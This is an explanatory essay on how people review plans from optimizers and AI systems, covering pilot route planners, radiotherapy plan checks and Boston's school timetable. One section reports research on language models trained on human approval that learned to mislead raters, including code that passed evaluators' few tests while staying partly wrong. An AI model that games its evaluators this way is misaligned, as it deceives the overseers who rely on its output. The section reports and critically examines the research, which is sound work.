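Some optimizers return a rule for making plans instead of a single plan. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. One result is a short rule that helps Borg, Google's scheduler, choose which machine in a data centre should run each job.

For each machine, let c be the share of its free processing capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a score of

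−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg picks the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.25 and scores −2.5. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. Putting the job on the second machine would leave it with plenty of memory but only two processors, so some of the memory might go to waste. The rule avoids this by favouring machines on which the job uses similar shares of both.

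Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule for assigning computing jobs had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It lists the advantages of readable code as "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". A reader can see that the formula depends only on processors and memory, and can ask whether it should also include electricity prices. A list of a million job assignments would not show which factors were used. But the announcement describes no test of whether engineers find more faults when they can read the rule. The formula alone also doesn't show how well it works across a whole data centre, so Google had to measure that.

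A reviewer learns less from reading code when the code is a search program. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the logistics company FM Logistic used the system to improve its routing by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. A dispatcher who read a routing algorithm would learn how it looks for routes, but not why one street comes before another on a particular day. Some designs are hard to judge even when experts can read them, so engineers need tests to trust them. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described one of AlphaEvolve's circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the company's next generation of chips.

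The question is becoming more practical, because Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Beyer (2026).

### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

An explanation that improves judgement should make people accept more good suggestions and reject more bad ones, while one that is merely persuasive will make them accept more of both.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some people also saw a written explanation, some saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, and some saw both.

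| Addition | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate assessments | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

Neither addition helped people reject wrong advice. The small drop with written explanations could be due to chance, but the larger drop with separate assessments was statistically significant. People accepted more advice when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions.

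Overall accuracy still rose, from 61.8% with neither addition to 66.9% with both, because most of the advice was correct. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%. If the shifts were the same at any level of AI accuracy, showing separate assessments would improve decisions only if the AI was right more than about 55% of the time. A display that persuades people to accept advice, whether right or wrong, can therefore look helpful in an experiment that reports only overall accuracy.

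The type of explanation may affect whether people follow wrong suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people more likely to follow them, while highlighting within the text had no notable effect. Highlighting may leave more of the judgement to the reader.

People can rely on AI advice too little as well as too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams working with AI systems. When teams started with the right answer, wrong AI advice misled them 1.7% of the time, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice. But the rate at which teams were misled rose above 10% when AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. The features of explanations that people trusted differed from those that predicted a correct answer.

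There is less evidence about plans. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. With explanations, the average number of correct decisions rose from 1.52 out of 2 to 1.76. Before people decided, though, the explanations told them whether the plan was correct and, if it wasn't, what had gone wrong, so the experiment tested whether people use the result of a reliable check. They still got 12% of decisions wrong. The experiment didn't test whether a planner's own account of its reasoning helps people find faults.

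Reviewers can miss faults even in a plan written in plain language. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people on plans that a language model wrote for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Three of the six plans were flawed. Among people who could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21%, depending on the task, judged correctly whether to trust the flawed ones, and most of the rest trusted a plan they shouldn't have. In one task, the plan put two actions into a single step, and the software then missed one of the transactions.

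Letting people edit the plans raised the average quality of one plan from 2.0 out of 5 to about 2.3, but lowered the three perfect plans to between 4.3 and 4.8. People who can't tell good plans from bad ones may make the good ones worse.

### Planners trained on human approval

Unlike most routing programs, language models often learn from human approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't detect an error, this training may favour answers that hide errors well.

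In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then hired people to judge the results within 3 minutes for an answer and 10 for a program. They reported that training made people approve more of the output but barely improved its correctness. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The share of incorrect programs that people accepted rose by about 18 percentage points.

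In the programming task, evaluators usually tried only two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were still partly wrong. A planner could in principle do the same if its reviewers always checked the same few routes.

But the experiment had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the stories. The language model saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer, so training could only make its answers sound more convincing. After they corrected these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in the one version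 they reran. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming task, where the code had also truncated about a third of the problems.

The critique by Chandna and colleagues considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it matters less for planners whose reviewers can't check the plans. Someone approving a roster for thousands of crew members is much like a reward model that wasn't given the story, since both have to judge by appearances. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. Dispatchers are users too, so training a planner on whether they accept or reject its routes could create the same incentive.

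None of these experiments trained a planner on approval and measured whether people then accepted more faulty plans. The closest evidence comes from Balepur and colleagues, who tested six reward models on their pairs of plans. The reward models picked the more helpful plan only 51% to 60% of the time, and mostly did better at picking the one people preferred. A planner trained on these models' scores would probably learn to write plans that people like, with little pressure to make them work. This is a reason to expect that people would accept more faulty plans after such training, but so far researchers have reported that effect only for text and code.

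## How a suggested plan changes a reviewer's judgement

Explanations do little to help people reject bad advice, perhaps partly because a suggested plan changes what people look at before they judge it. A pilot who is given the computer's route only has to decide whether it looks acceptable, whereas finding a route on an empty map requires studying the weather.

To measure automation bias, experimenters compare people who see a faulty suggestion with similar people who don't. They also need problems on which the suggestion is good, because someone who ignored every suggestion would show no automation bias but also get no benefit from the program.

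### Thirty pilots and a route planner

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, ran an experiment with 30 airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours on commercial aircraft. Each pilot had to reroute a flight around storms soon after take-off. A flight-planning program displayed the weather on a map and calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes for any route.

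The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. In the sketching version, pilots drew routes by clicking on navigation points. The on-request version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain, and returned the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had the same tools, but began each case by suggesting a route with no forecast turbulence or rain. All pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order.

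| Case | Choice counted | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer's route north of the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | The faster way round, to the north | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | The computer's risky eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | The shorter way round, to the north | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The differences in the first two cases were statistically significant. In Case 1, every pilot went north, but six of those who sketched stayed further from the storm than the computer's route did. They had to build the route one leg at a time, and at one point choose between turning towards their destination, close to the forecast storm, and continuing further north. To make that choice they zoomed in on the map, and several began to ask what would happen if the storm moved. Nearly all the pilots with the route-finding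 tool looked at its route on the national map and decided it was fine.

Case 1 shows that the way a program presents a plan can determine whether anyone thinks about the plan's assumptions. It doesn't show automation bias, because both routes were reasonable. Layton and colleagues admit that when they designed the case, they too did not consider that uncertainty about the forecast might lead pilots to choose a wider detour.

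### A forecast treated as certain

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, some of them too high to fly over. With its default limits of no turbulence and no rain, the program returned a route to the east that passed between two severe storms. Thunderstorms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two might have merged. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the program returned a better route to the west.

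The stricter limits therefore produced the more dangerous plan. The program treated the forecast as certain, so a route that narrowly missed a storm met the constraints just as well as one that stayed far away. An airline roster with no slack has the same weakness.

Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the eastern route chose it, as did three of the ten who could request a route and one of the ten who sketched routes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The count is correct, but it is weak evidence that the design caused the difference. If the automatic and sketching versions had the same effect, a gap at least as large as four against one would still appear about 30% of the time. The researchers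 would have needed 30 to 40 pilots in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 40% and 10%.

The order of the cases may also have mattered. The program had given the pilots two good routes before Case 3, so they had some reason to trust it. That makes the test more realistic, since a program that airlines buy will usually be right, but the result might not apply to pilots using the program for the first time.

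### Why comparing routes didn't protect them

In Case 3, most pilots with the automatic version looked for alternatives to the computer's route, so they did not trust it blindly. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of those who sketched and three of those who could request a route. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic group, because the computer had already drawn one of their routes.

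Several pilots produced the western route, saw that the forecast included moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and ruled it out. They saw no other plausible option, so they went back to the eastern route the computer had suggested. Psychologists call this strategy *elimination by aspects*: a person drops an option as soon as it fails on one criterion, without weighing its faults against those of the other options. The pilots did not examine the eastern route as critically. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

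People also do this without a computer's help. The pilot who sketched the eastern route chose each navigation point for being further from the nearest storm than the alternative, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He too said afterwards that the western route was better. But a computer's suggestion makes the habit riskier, because a pilot who has rejected every alternative can still accept the finished plan it provides.

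Suppose a reviewer starts with a bad suggestion and considers good alternatives one at a time, rejecting any that has a flaw on any of three criteria. If each alternative has an independent 20% chance of a minor flaw on each criterion, the reviewer rejects it with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A reviewer who considers just one alternative therefore keeps the bad plan about half the time. With two alternatives this falls to 24%, and with three to 12%.

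Layton and colleagues therefore think "overreliance" explains too little to guide a designer. Telling these pilots to trust the computer less might have changed little, because they were already checking its route against others. Making them apply every criterion to the suggested route as well might have helped more.

### What the suggestions improved

In Case 2, a line of storms lay across the route of a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago. The southern storm looked smaller, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Only one of the 20 pilots with the route-finding tool went south. In Case 3, one pilot who sketched went so far east around the storms that the flight would have used 24% more fuel than the western route.

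Three of the pilots who sketched in Case 2 never opened the wind map. Seven of the ten who could request a route didn't open it either, but most of them still got the better route because the program had taken the wind into account. In Case 3, relying on the program was dangerous because it had left out the uncertainty in the forecast. Pilots can't tell these situations apart unless they know what the program includes.

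Whether automatic suggestions are worth having depends on how often they are good and how much harm the bad ones do. In Cases 2 and 3, a good suggestion raised the share of pilots who chose well by 40 percentage points, and a bad one raised the share who chose badly by 30 points. If those figures hold and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, suggestions help overall when more than 43% of them are good. If flying between two severe storms is 100 times as bad as arriving eight minutes late, more than 98.7% must be good. These numbers are very rough because each group had only ten pilots.

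Case 4 had no clearly correct answer. Going south around a storm near Dallas took three minutes longer but followed the pilots' usual rule of passing upwind of storms. More pilots in the automatic group took the computer's northern route, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Layton and colleagues suggest the effect was weaker because there were few plausible routes.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) draws on both groups and concludes that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. The 30 pilots in that paper appear to be the ones from the first experiment, so only the dispatchers add new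 evidence.

### Recommending an airport or marking its problems

A program can also point out which facts matter and leave the plan to the user. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with recommending options, using a flight simulator and 32 professional pilots, who had to decide where to land when they couldn't continue to their destination. One version of the program scored the nearby airports in an emergency and recommended up to three. Another, called continuous support, marked possible problems at each airport in yellow or red throughout the flight, without recommending any. A third version combined the two, and a fourth gave only the raw information.

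In the first scenario, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. All eight pilots with the recommending version considered the options at the top of its list, and only two came up with any of their own. With continuous support, six of the eight did. A difference that large would appear by chance about 13% of the time, so it is only suggestive.

Another scenario tested a recommendation with a hidden fault. A power cut closed Hamburg's airport about an hour before landing, and the program recommended Hanover, the usual substitute. The program didn't take traffic into account, and many other flights to Hamburg would also need somewhere to land. In the real event that the scenario was based on, Hanover filled up. Four other pilots who had helped prepare the experiment raised this problem without prompting.

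All 16 pilots who saw recommendations in the Hamburg scenario also considered options of their own. This is only partly reassuring, because asking the airline for its preferences counted as considering other options, and the airline's answer included Hanover. Zhang and colleagues had also told the pilots that the program ignored anything missing from its table, and encouraged them to think beyond it. Even so, three of the 16 found none of their own options satisfactory and fell back on a recommendation, as several pilots had done in Case 3 thirty years earlier.

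Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support let pilots think more about factors outside the program. Combining it with recommendations led to faster decisions, perhaps because the pilots already knew the situation when the emergency began. During normal flight, some had already planned for a hypothetical emergency. The combination is a promising way to reduce automation bias without slowing decisions, but with eight pilots per version, the experiment could have missed small or moderate differences in how often they accepted a bad airport.

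Speed matters in an emergency, and a list of actions can be the wrong kind of help. In November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32 broke apart after take-off from Singapore, and debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe how the crew spent much of the next 90 minutes on actions listed on the warning display. The display often listed the same steps again, even as a fuel leak was unbalancing the aircraft. The crew made a workable landing plan only after they set the list aside and asked which systems still worked.

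### Why a plan is harder to reject than a label

Most experiments on AI advice use much simpler tasks than reviewing a plan. Zhang and colleagues note that almost all studies of recommendations have used artificial problems and participants without professional expertise. Participants typically choose a label, such as whether a price is reasonable. These studies often find that a person working with AI does worse than the better of the two would alone.

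Such results from experiments with labels are good evidence that people give machine advice the wrong weight, but they may underestimate how often people accept bad plans. When there are only two labels, someone who rejects the wrong one has found the right one, but a dispatcher who rejects a route still has to produce another. That takes work, and two of the pilots who sketched in Case 3 made six attempts each before settling on a route. The effort gives people a reason to accept a plan whether or not they trust it. Louisville's school leaders were in this position in August 2023, when they had a list of expected delays but no other bus plan.

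Other differences work in the opposite direction. A reviewer can repair one leg of a route and keep the rest, whereas a wrong label can only be replaced. A plan may also contain visible signs of trouble, such as a route crossing a state line and doubling back. In Case 3, though, the western route had the more visible problem, because the map showed its turbulence but not the uncertainty in the forecast for the storms beside the eastern route.

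Mistakes in planning are also harder to count. A label is usually right or wrong, but experts can reasonably disagree about a plan, as they did in Case 4. Zhang and colleagues say that most decisions about where to divert have no inherently right answer. To measure automation bias clearly, researchers therefore have to build a case around a known fault, and the result depends partly on how well they hide that fault.

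### Asking for the person's plan first

The most direct remedy is to have people decide before they see the computer's answer. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which this worked, as did making people wait for the answer. But people dislike both methods, and they get no help while they work on their own answer. In Case 2, that would have left four pilots with a slow southern route, at least until they saw the computer's route.

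Pilots could still get most of the benefit of the computer's plan if they saw it after sketching their own. A pilot who had sketched the southern route would see that the computer's route saved eight minutes, and could ask why. In Case 3, a pilot would already have a route when the poor suggestion arrived, so rejecting it would no longer mean starting again. Layton and colleagues did not test this order, so its advantage for flight planning is only a prediction.

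Some pilots in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues chose to ignore the recommendations until they had decided, and then felt confirmed if the program recommended the same airport. Agreement is useful evidence only if the two judgements are independent. If neither the pilot nor the program accounts for traffic, they may agree on Hanover and both be wrong. Other pilots edited the program's criteria until it recommended the airport they already favoured, and took that as confirmation too.

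Nobody can produce a complete alternative to a large plan before seeing the program's. AlphaRoute's plan for Louisville had more than 33,000 stops. But reviewers could write down beforehand what an acceptable plan must look like, including the longest ride they would allow, and note which schools are hardest to reach on time. They could also draw a few difficult routes by hand, then compare them with the program's. That would give them a standard that the program's plan had not influenced.

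### Criticizing a plan instead of proposing one

Alternatively, the person can make the plan and the program can look for mistakes in it. The best comparison of the two approaches is a 1990s experiment in which 32 medical technologists had to identify antibodies in patients' blood (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*). One version of the program completed parts of the analysis on request, and the other criticized the technologists' work as they went along. Technologists made 29% more errors with the version that completed parts of the analysis.

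That is a relative difference, so for every 100 errors with the critic there were 129 with the other version. This was a pilot study, and identifying an antibody is closer to choosing a label than to planning a route. Still, the result suggests that people stay more alert when they do the work themselves, even if a program is checking for mistakes.

A critic still misses problems that its program doesn't account for. In Case 3, a critic that treated the forecast as certain would have flagged the turbulence on the western route and nothing on the eastern one. Layton and colleagues propose a warning whenever a route passes too close to a developing storm, but the program's designers have to anticipate that danger. Having people draw up the plan first also becomes impractical as plans grow, although a program could criticize the changes they make to an existing plan. In Louisville, it could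 have warned staff that adding a stop would make the bus late for two more schools.

### Showing how uncertain a plan is

According to Zhang and colleagues, showing people a program's confidence has repeatedly helped them judge when to rely on it. The confidence figures must be *calibrated*, which means that about 90 of every 100 suggestions shown with 90% confidence are right. Programs can be confident and wrong. For example, a program that treats a forecast as certain would show full confidence in the eastern route.

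For plans, showing which assumption is uncertain may be more useful. Suppose one route passes 15 miles from the forecast edge of a storm and another passes 60 miles from it. If errors in the edge's position follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 miles, the storm has about a 23% chance of reaching the closer route and a 0.1% chance of reaching the other. A map that shows only the forecast makes both routes look clear. Adding the two percentages would give a pilot a reason to doubt the closer route, and the pilot might accept some turbulence to avoid it.

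People can also learn in advance when a program is likely to be wrong. Woroch and Zingale (2019), in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, describe a US Federal Aviation Administration experiment in which novices rerouted aircraft around severe weather while doing two other tasks. Those given extra training on when the program's recommendations would be more or less useful made better use of it, especially when they were busy. In a follow-up with two groups of eight, practising with the program during training improved people's first attempt but not their later performance. What people know about a tool's weak points may therefore matter more than how they learn it, though the groups were too small to be sure.

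### Learning from what people accept

Some commercial planning programs ask users for an explanation only when they reject a suggestion. Aerospace America reports that Flyways, a program that suggests routes to airline dispatchers, asks for a reason when a dispatcher dismisses a suggestion. The answer can reveal something the program left out, such as a weather problem. But if accepting a route takes no explanation, a busy dispatcher has a small extra reason to accept it.

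Flyways also learns from what dispatchers accept and reject, so if they accept a poor route, it could learn to suggest similar ones. To prevent this, the company would have to check how accepted routes turned out, including how close the aircraft came to bad weather, before counting them as successes.

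## Approval that does not stop faulty plans

A dispatcher may have every opportunity to reject a poor route, but many people who approve plans have much less. Approval can stop a faulty plan only if the approver has enough time to study it, information that would reveal the fault, the competence to recognize it and the authority to reject the plan. If any of these is missing, the result is rubber-stamp approval, however conscientious the approver is. In Louisville, the school board lacked information and the principals lacked authority.

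Automation bias is a separate problem, because it can affect even a reviewer who meets all four conditions. The pilots who accepted the risky route between two storms were experienced and free to choose another, and training them to question the forecast might have helped. Louisville's board could not have judged the routes however sceptical it was, because nobody had drawn them yet.

### How often reviewers catch faults in radiotherapy plans

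Radiotherapy, which treats cancer with beams of radiation, offers unusually good measurements of how well approval works. A CT scan shows the patient's anatomy, and staff or software outline the tumour and nearby organs. A doctor prescribes a dose in grays (Gy), and an optimizer searches for beam settings that deliver it to the tumour and spare the organs. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) used a prostate cancer protocol that requires the median dose to the target to be within 1% of 60 Gy and allows no more than 3% of the rectum to receive 60 Gy. A medical physicist reviews the finished plan, and the therapists who operate the machine make further checks.

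Gopan, Zeng and colleagues studied three years of one hospital's reports of near misses that could have been severe or critical in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (2016). Of these, 356 began before the physicist's review. The researchers judged that the review could not have revealed 176 of them. Of the other 180, 125 reached the review, and physicists caught 47 of those (38%). *Quantifying the Effectiveness of the Physics Pre-Treatment Plan Review* (2015) analyzed two years of records from the University of Washington and reported a similar rate, 31 of 73 (42%).

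Records like these leave out faults that nobody noticed, which makes the review look better than it is. It may also look worse than it is, because physicists may fix some faults without filing a report. Planting faults avoids both problems, because the researchers know how many there are. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness*, put 17 kinds of error into six mock charts and gave the charts to eight physicists, who caught 67% of the errors. The rate depended heavily on the kind of error, and the table shows the highest and lowest rates they reported. The isocentre is the point where the beams meet, and it has to be in the right place in the patient's body.

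| Planted fault | Share caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre on the reference image | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescription | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality test | 85% | 58–96% |
| Isocentre misplaced in the planning software | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

A physicist can find a wrong dose by comparing two numbers. A wrong scan is harder to catch because everything else in the plan can be consistent, so the reviewer has to think to ask where the scan came from.

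Doctors also review one another's plans in meetings called chart rounds. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds* (2020), Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly inserted faulty plans into the weekly meetings at random, and the doctors caught 55% of those with clinically significant problems. The rate rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the last four, as more of the doctors learned that a study was under way. *Quality assurance peer review chart rounds in 2011* (2012), a survey of American teaching hospitals, found that doctors spent a median of 2.7 minutes on each patient in these meetings.

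The figures of 38%, 67% and 55% can't be used to rank the three kinds of review, because each study used different faults. Suppose physicists always catch 92% of wrong doses and 38% of misplaced isocentres. If half of the faults are of each kind, they catch 65% overall. If four out of five are misplaced isocentres, they catch 49%. Expectations may matter too, because the mock charts contained several faults each, and physicists who know that a chart is a test have more reason to keep looking than they do in routine work.

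### Faults that people introduced

Most of the errors physicists find have little to do with the optimizer. *Failure mode and effects analysis for errors detected during pretreatment physics plan* reports that physicists at a Taiwanese hospital found 201 errors in 1,406 plans during 2019.

| Where the error was | Errors |
|---|---|
| Handwritten notes in the patient's chart | 89 |
| Data entry in the system that runs treatments | 52 |
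| Settings in the planning software, or hand calculations | 49 |
| Dose to the tumour or organs | 7 |
| Choice or transfer of images | 4 |

People introduced at least the 141 errors in the first two rows by copying or entering information incorrectly. Only the seven dose problems concern the quality of the optimized plan, and some of those may have come from the planner's settings.

The therapists then found 140 more errors in plans that had passed the review. Many were minor, such as a missing reference image or a wrong plan name. In May 2020 the hospital replaced paper charts with electronic ones, so nobody had to copy the figures by hand. Removing this step worked better than checking for the errors it caused. The most common error, a wrong handwritten instruction for moving the patient into position, fell from 40 cases in 2019 to none in 2020.

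More automation removes some of these steps but not all. In the experiment by Court and colleagues, a program automatically outlined the organs and optimized the beams for 20 prostate patients. The user entered only the prescription, the targets and the *margin*, an extra distance around each target that allows for movement. For five patients, the researchers deliberately entered wrong values. Two plans had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60, and four had a margin of 3 millimetres where the protocol required 4 to 6.

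The optimizer followed its inputs, and the plans met their dose objectives for the targets as entered. With the correct margins, the minimum dose covering 98% of the prostate target was typically 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy. A bus route that meets its ride limit only because a travel time is wrong fails in the same way.

Five physicists reviewed the plans. Two never commented on margins and so missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they also flagged between 37% and 87% of the plans with correct margins. At the middle rate of 69%, a physicist who reviewed 100 plans, five of them wrong, would flag all five along with 66 good ones, and colleagues might soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

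These physicists had the authority to object, but they lacked a reliable way to see the fault. The researchers withheld the form showing the margin that had been entered, because they assumed busy reviewers often don't look at it. Measuring a three-dimensional margin on a screen is hard, and a second program redraws it slightly differently. In half of the plans, the target's label indicated whether the margin was standard, but this made no difference. The physicists may not have expected to find that information in a label.

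They did better with prescriptions. Four of the five noticed the wrong dose in the first ten plans, and three did in the second ten. Across both sets, that is about 70%, although the paper gives 80%.

### When a second check repeats the first

Suppose a check catches 38 of 100 faulty plans and misses 62. A second check, used alone, would catch 55 of the 100. If its misses are unrelated to the first check's, it stops about 34 of the 62, and 28 remain. If it would also have caught all 38 that the first check caught, it stops only 17 more, and 45 remain.

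The second case is quite possible. Suppose neither reviewer can see 40 of the 100 faults, perhaps because both look at the same screen and neither has the form with the margins. One reviewer catches 38 of the 60 visible faults and the other catches 55. Even if their misses among those 60 are independent, about two visible faults remain, along with all 40 that neither could see. A third reviewer with the same screen would add almost nothing, but one with the form might catch many of the 40.

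*Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* accordingly recommends several layers of review by different staff for high-risk items. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the physicist's review alone catches 63% of faults and all the checks together catch 97%. Three independent checks at 63% would catch 95%, and four would catch 98%. The estimate is therefore plausible if the layers check different things, as when a therapist positions the patient and a physicist reads the chart. Like other figures based on recorded faults, it leaves out those that every layer missed.

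### Automated checks, checklists and planted faults

Software can compare two numbers faster than a physicist and doesn't get tired. Gopan and colleagues estimated that it could catch 29% of the faults in their hospital's records and 64% of those in an international collection. Covington, Chen and colleagues automated 19 of the 33 items on their clinic's checklist (*Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation*, 2016). The software ran those checks in under three seconds, while physicists had needed more than four minutes.

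In the six months before the clinic introduced the software, errors in plans and records delayed 121 treatments. In the six months after, they delayed 48, and only four of those involved errors the software could have caught. The clinic also gave therapists a new checklist during this period, so the software may not explain the whole drop. Physicists still found about as many errors per day as before. Covington and colleagues think the software made errors easier to see, so physicists caught a larger share of them.

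Semeniuk and Wroe (2026), in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, ran a newer program on 159 plans that physicists had already approved and found errors in 37% of them. Most errors in the study were of low severity, such as scheduling two kinds of imaging when the doctor had ordered one. The physicist still has to confirm that the plan uses the correct scan, and every reviewer of the mock charts missed the use of a wrong one. Covington and colleagues planned to have software flag scans with suspicious dates, which would catch an old scan but not a recent scan of the wrong kind.

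Checklists remind people to look for faults that software can't find. In a test by Nealon and colleagues, eight physicists checking automatically generated plans caught 68% of planted faults without a checklist, and 88% with one two weeks later. Everyone used the checklist second, so practice may explain some of the gain. Most of the physicists thought the 90-item list was too long. The researchers cut it to 18 items and tested it on 14 trainees, randomly assigned to work with or without it. Trainees with the list caught 70% of the faults and those without it caught 53%, although the paper's averages imply 58% for those without it. The difference could be due to chance with either figure.

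Planted faults can also serve as training. Johnson, Schubert and colleagues (2024) recommend them in *AAPM WGPE report 394* because serious faults are rare enough that a physicist may check several plans before meeting one. In *Intentional creation of suboptimal, realistic dose distributions*, Gay, Gronberg and colleagues developed ways to produce flawed plans that look real to experienced clinicians. There is still little evidence on how much such training improves later reviews. The rising catch rate in the chart rounds suggests that reviewers look harder when they know a plan may be a test, but some may just have learned what the test cases looked like.

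Talcott and colleagues suggest shortening chart rounds and routinely inserting faulty plans. A department could also learn from the inserted plans what share of faults its reviewers catch, which few organizations know about any approval step. However, estimating a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points requires roughly 90 planted faults, or nearly two years at one a week. The department would also need a dependable way to remove every planted plan before it reached a patient.

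### Who could refuse Boston's school timetable?

In Boston in 2017, the people who stopped an optimized plan for school starting times had no formal role in approving it. The city's 125 public schools staggered their starts, at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that they could share buses. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an optimizer that chose new starting times and bus routes. The district wanted older pupils to start later, younger ones to get home before dark and the good starting times to be shared more fairly, all at a lower cost.

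The plan did well on these goals. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), the share of secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27% to over 94%, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33% to 15%. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that about 54% of pupils in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old timetable, fewer than 40% of pupils in each group did.

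But 84% of schools would have had new times, and 17 elementary schools would have moved by two hours or more. Some would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. The school committee approved the policy on 6 December. A week later, hundreds of people protested at its meeting, and committee members asked to revisit the times (QUEST, *School committee members call for board to 'revisit' bell times*, 2017). An online petition gathered more than 8,000 signatures. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, said she would vote against the schools' budget if the district kept the new times. On 22 December, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times.

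The committee had the authority to refuse the plan. Its members changed their minds within a week, which suggests that they had not understood what the policy would mean for individual schools. The district's 17 public meetings didn't give families that information either. In the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), one parent said that others remembered only general questions, such as whether they would favour an earlier start. Parents at a school that opens at 9:30 could say yes to that without wanting a 7:15 start.

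Once the times were public, each family could judge its own in seconds. Parents couldn't formally reject the plan, but they could pressure officials who could. They also had nine months before it took effect, and the old timetable still worked. Louisville's leaders had neither time nor an alternative. Authority to reject a plan is much more useful when there is a workable alternative.

The Boston case doesn't show that public refusal reliably stops bad plans, because many people think this plan was good. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito describes co-signing an article against the new times and then having second thoughts. The MIT team had shown him a photograph of the protesters, and nearly all of them were white, compared with about 15% of the district's pupils. Families who gained from the plan had less reason to protest. A protest shows how strongly the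 people hurt by a plan feel and how well they can organize, but it is a poor guide to whether the plan helps more people than it hurts.

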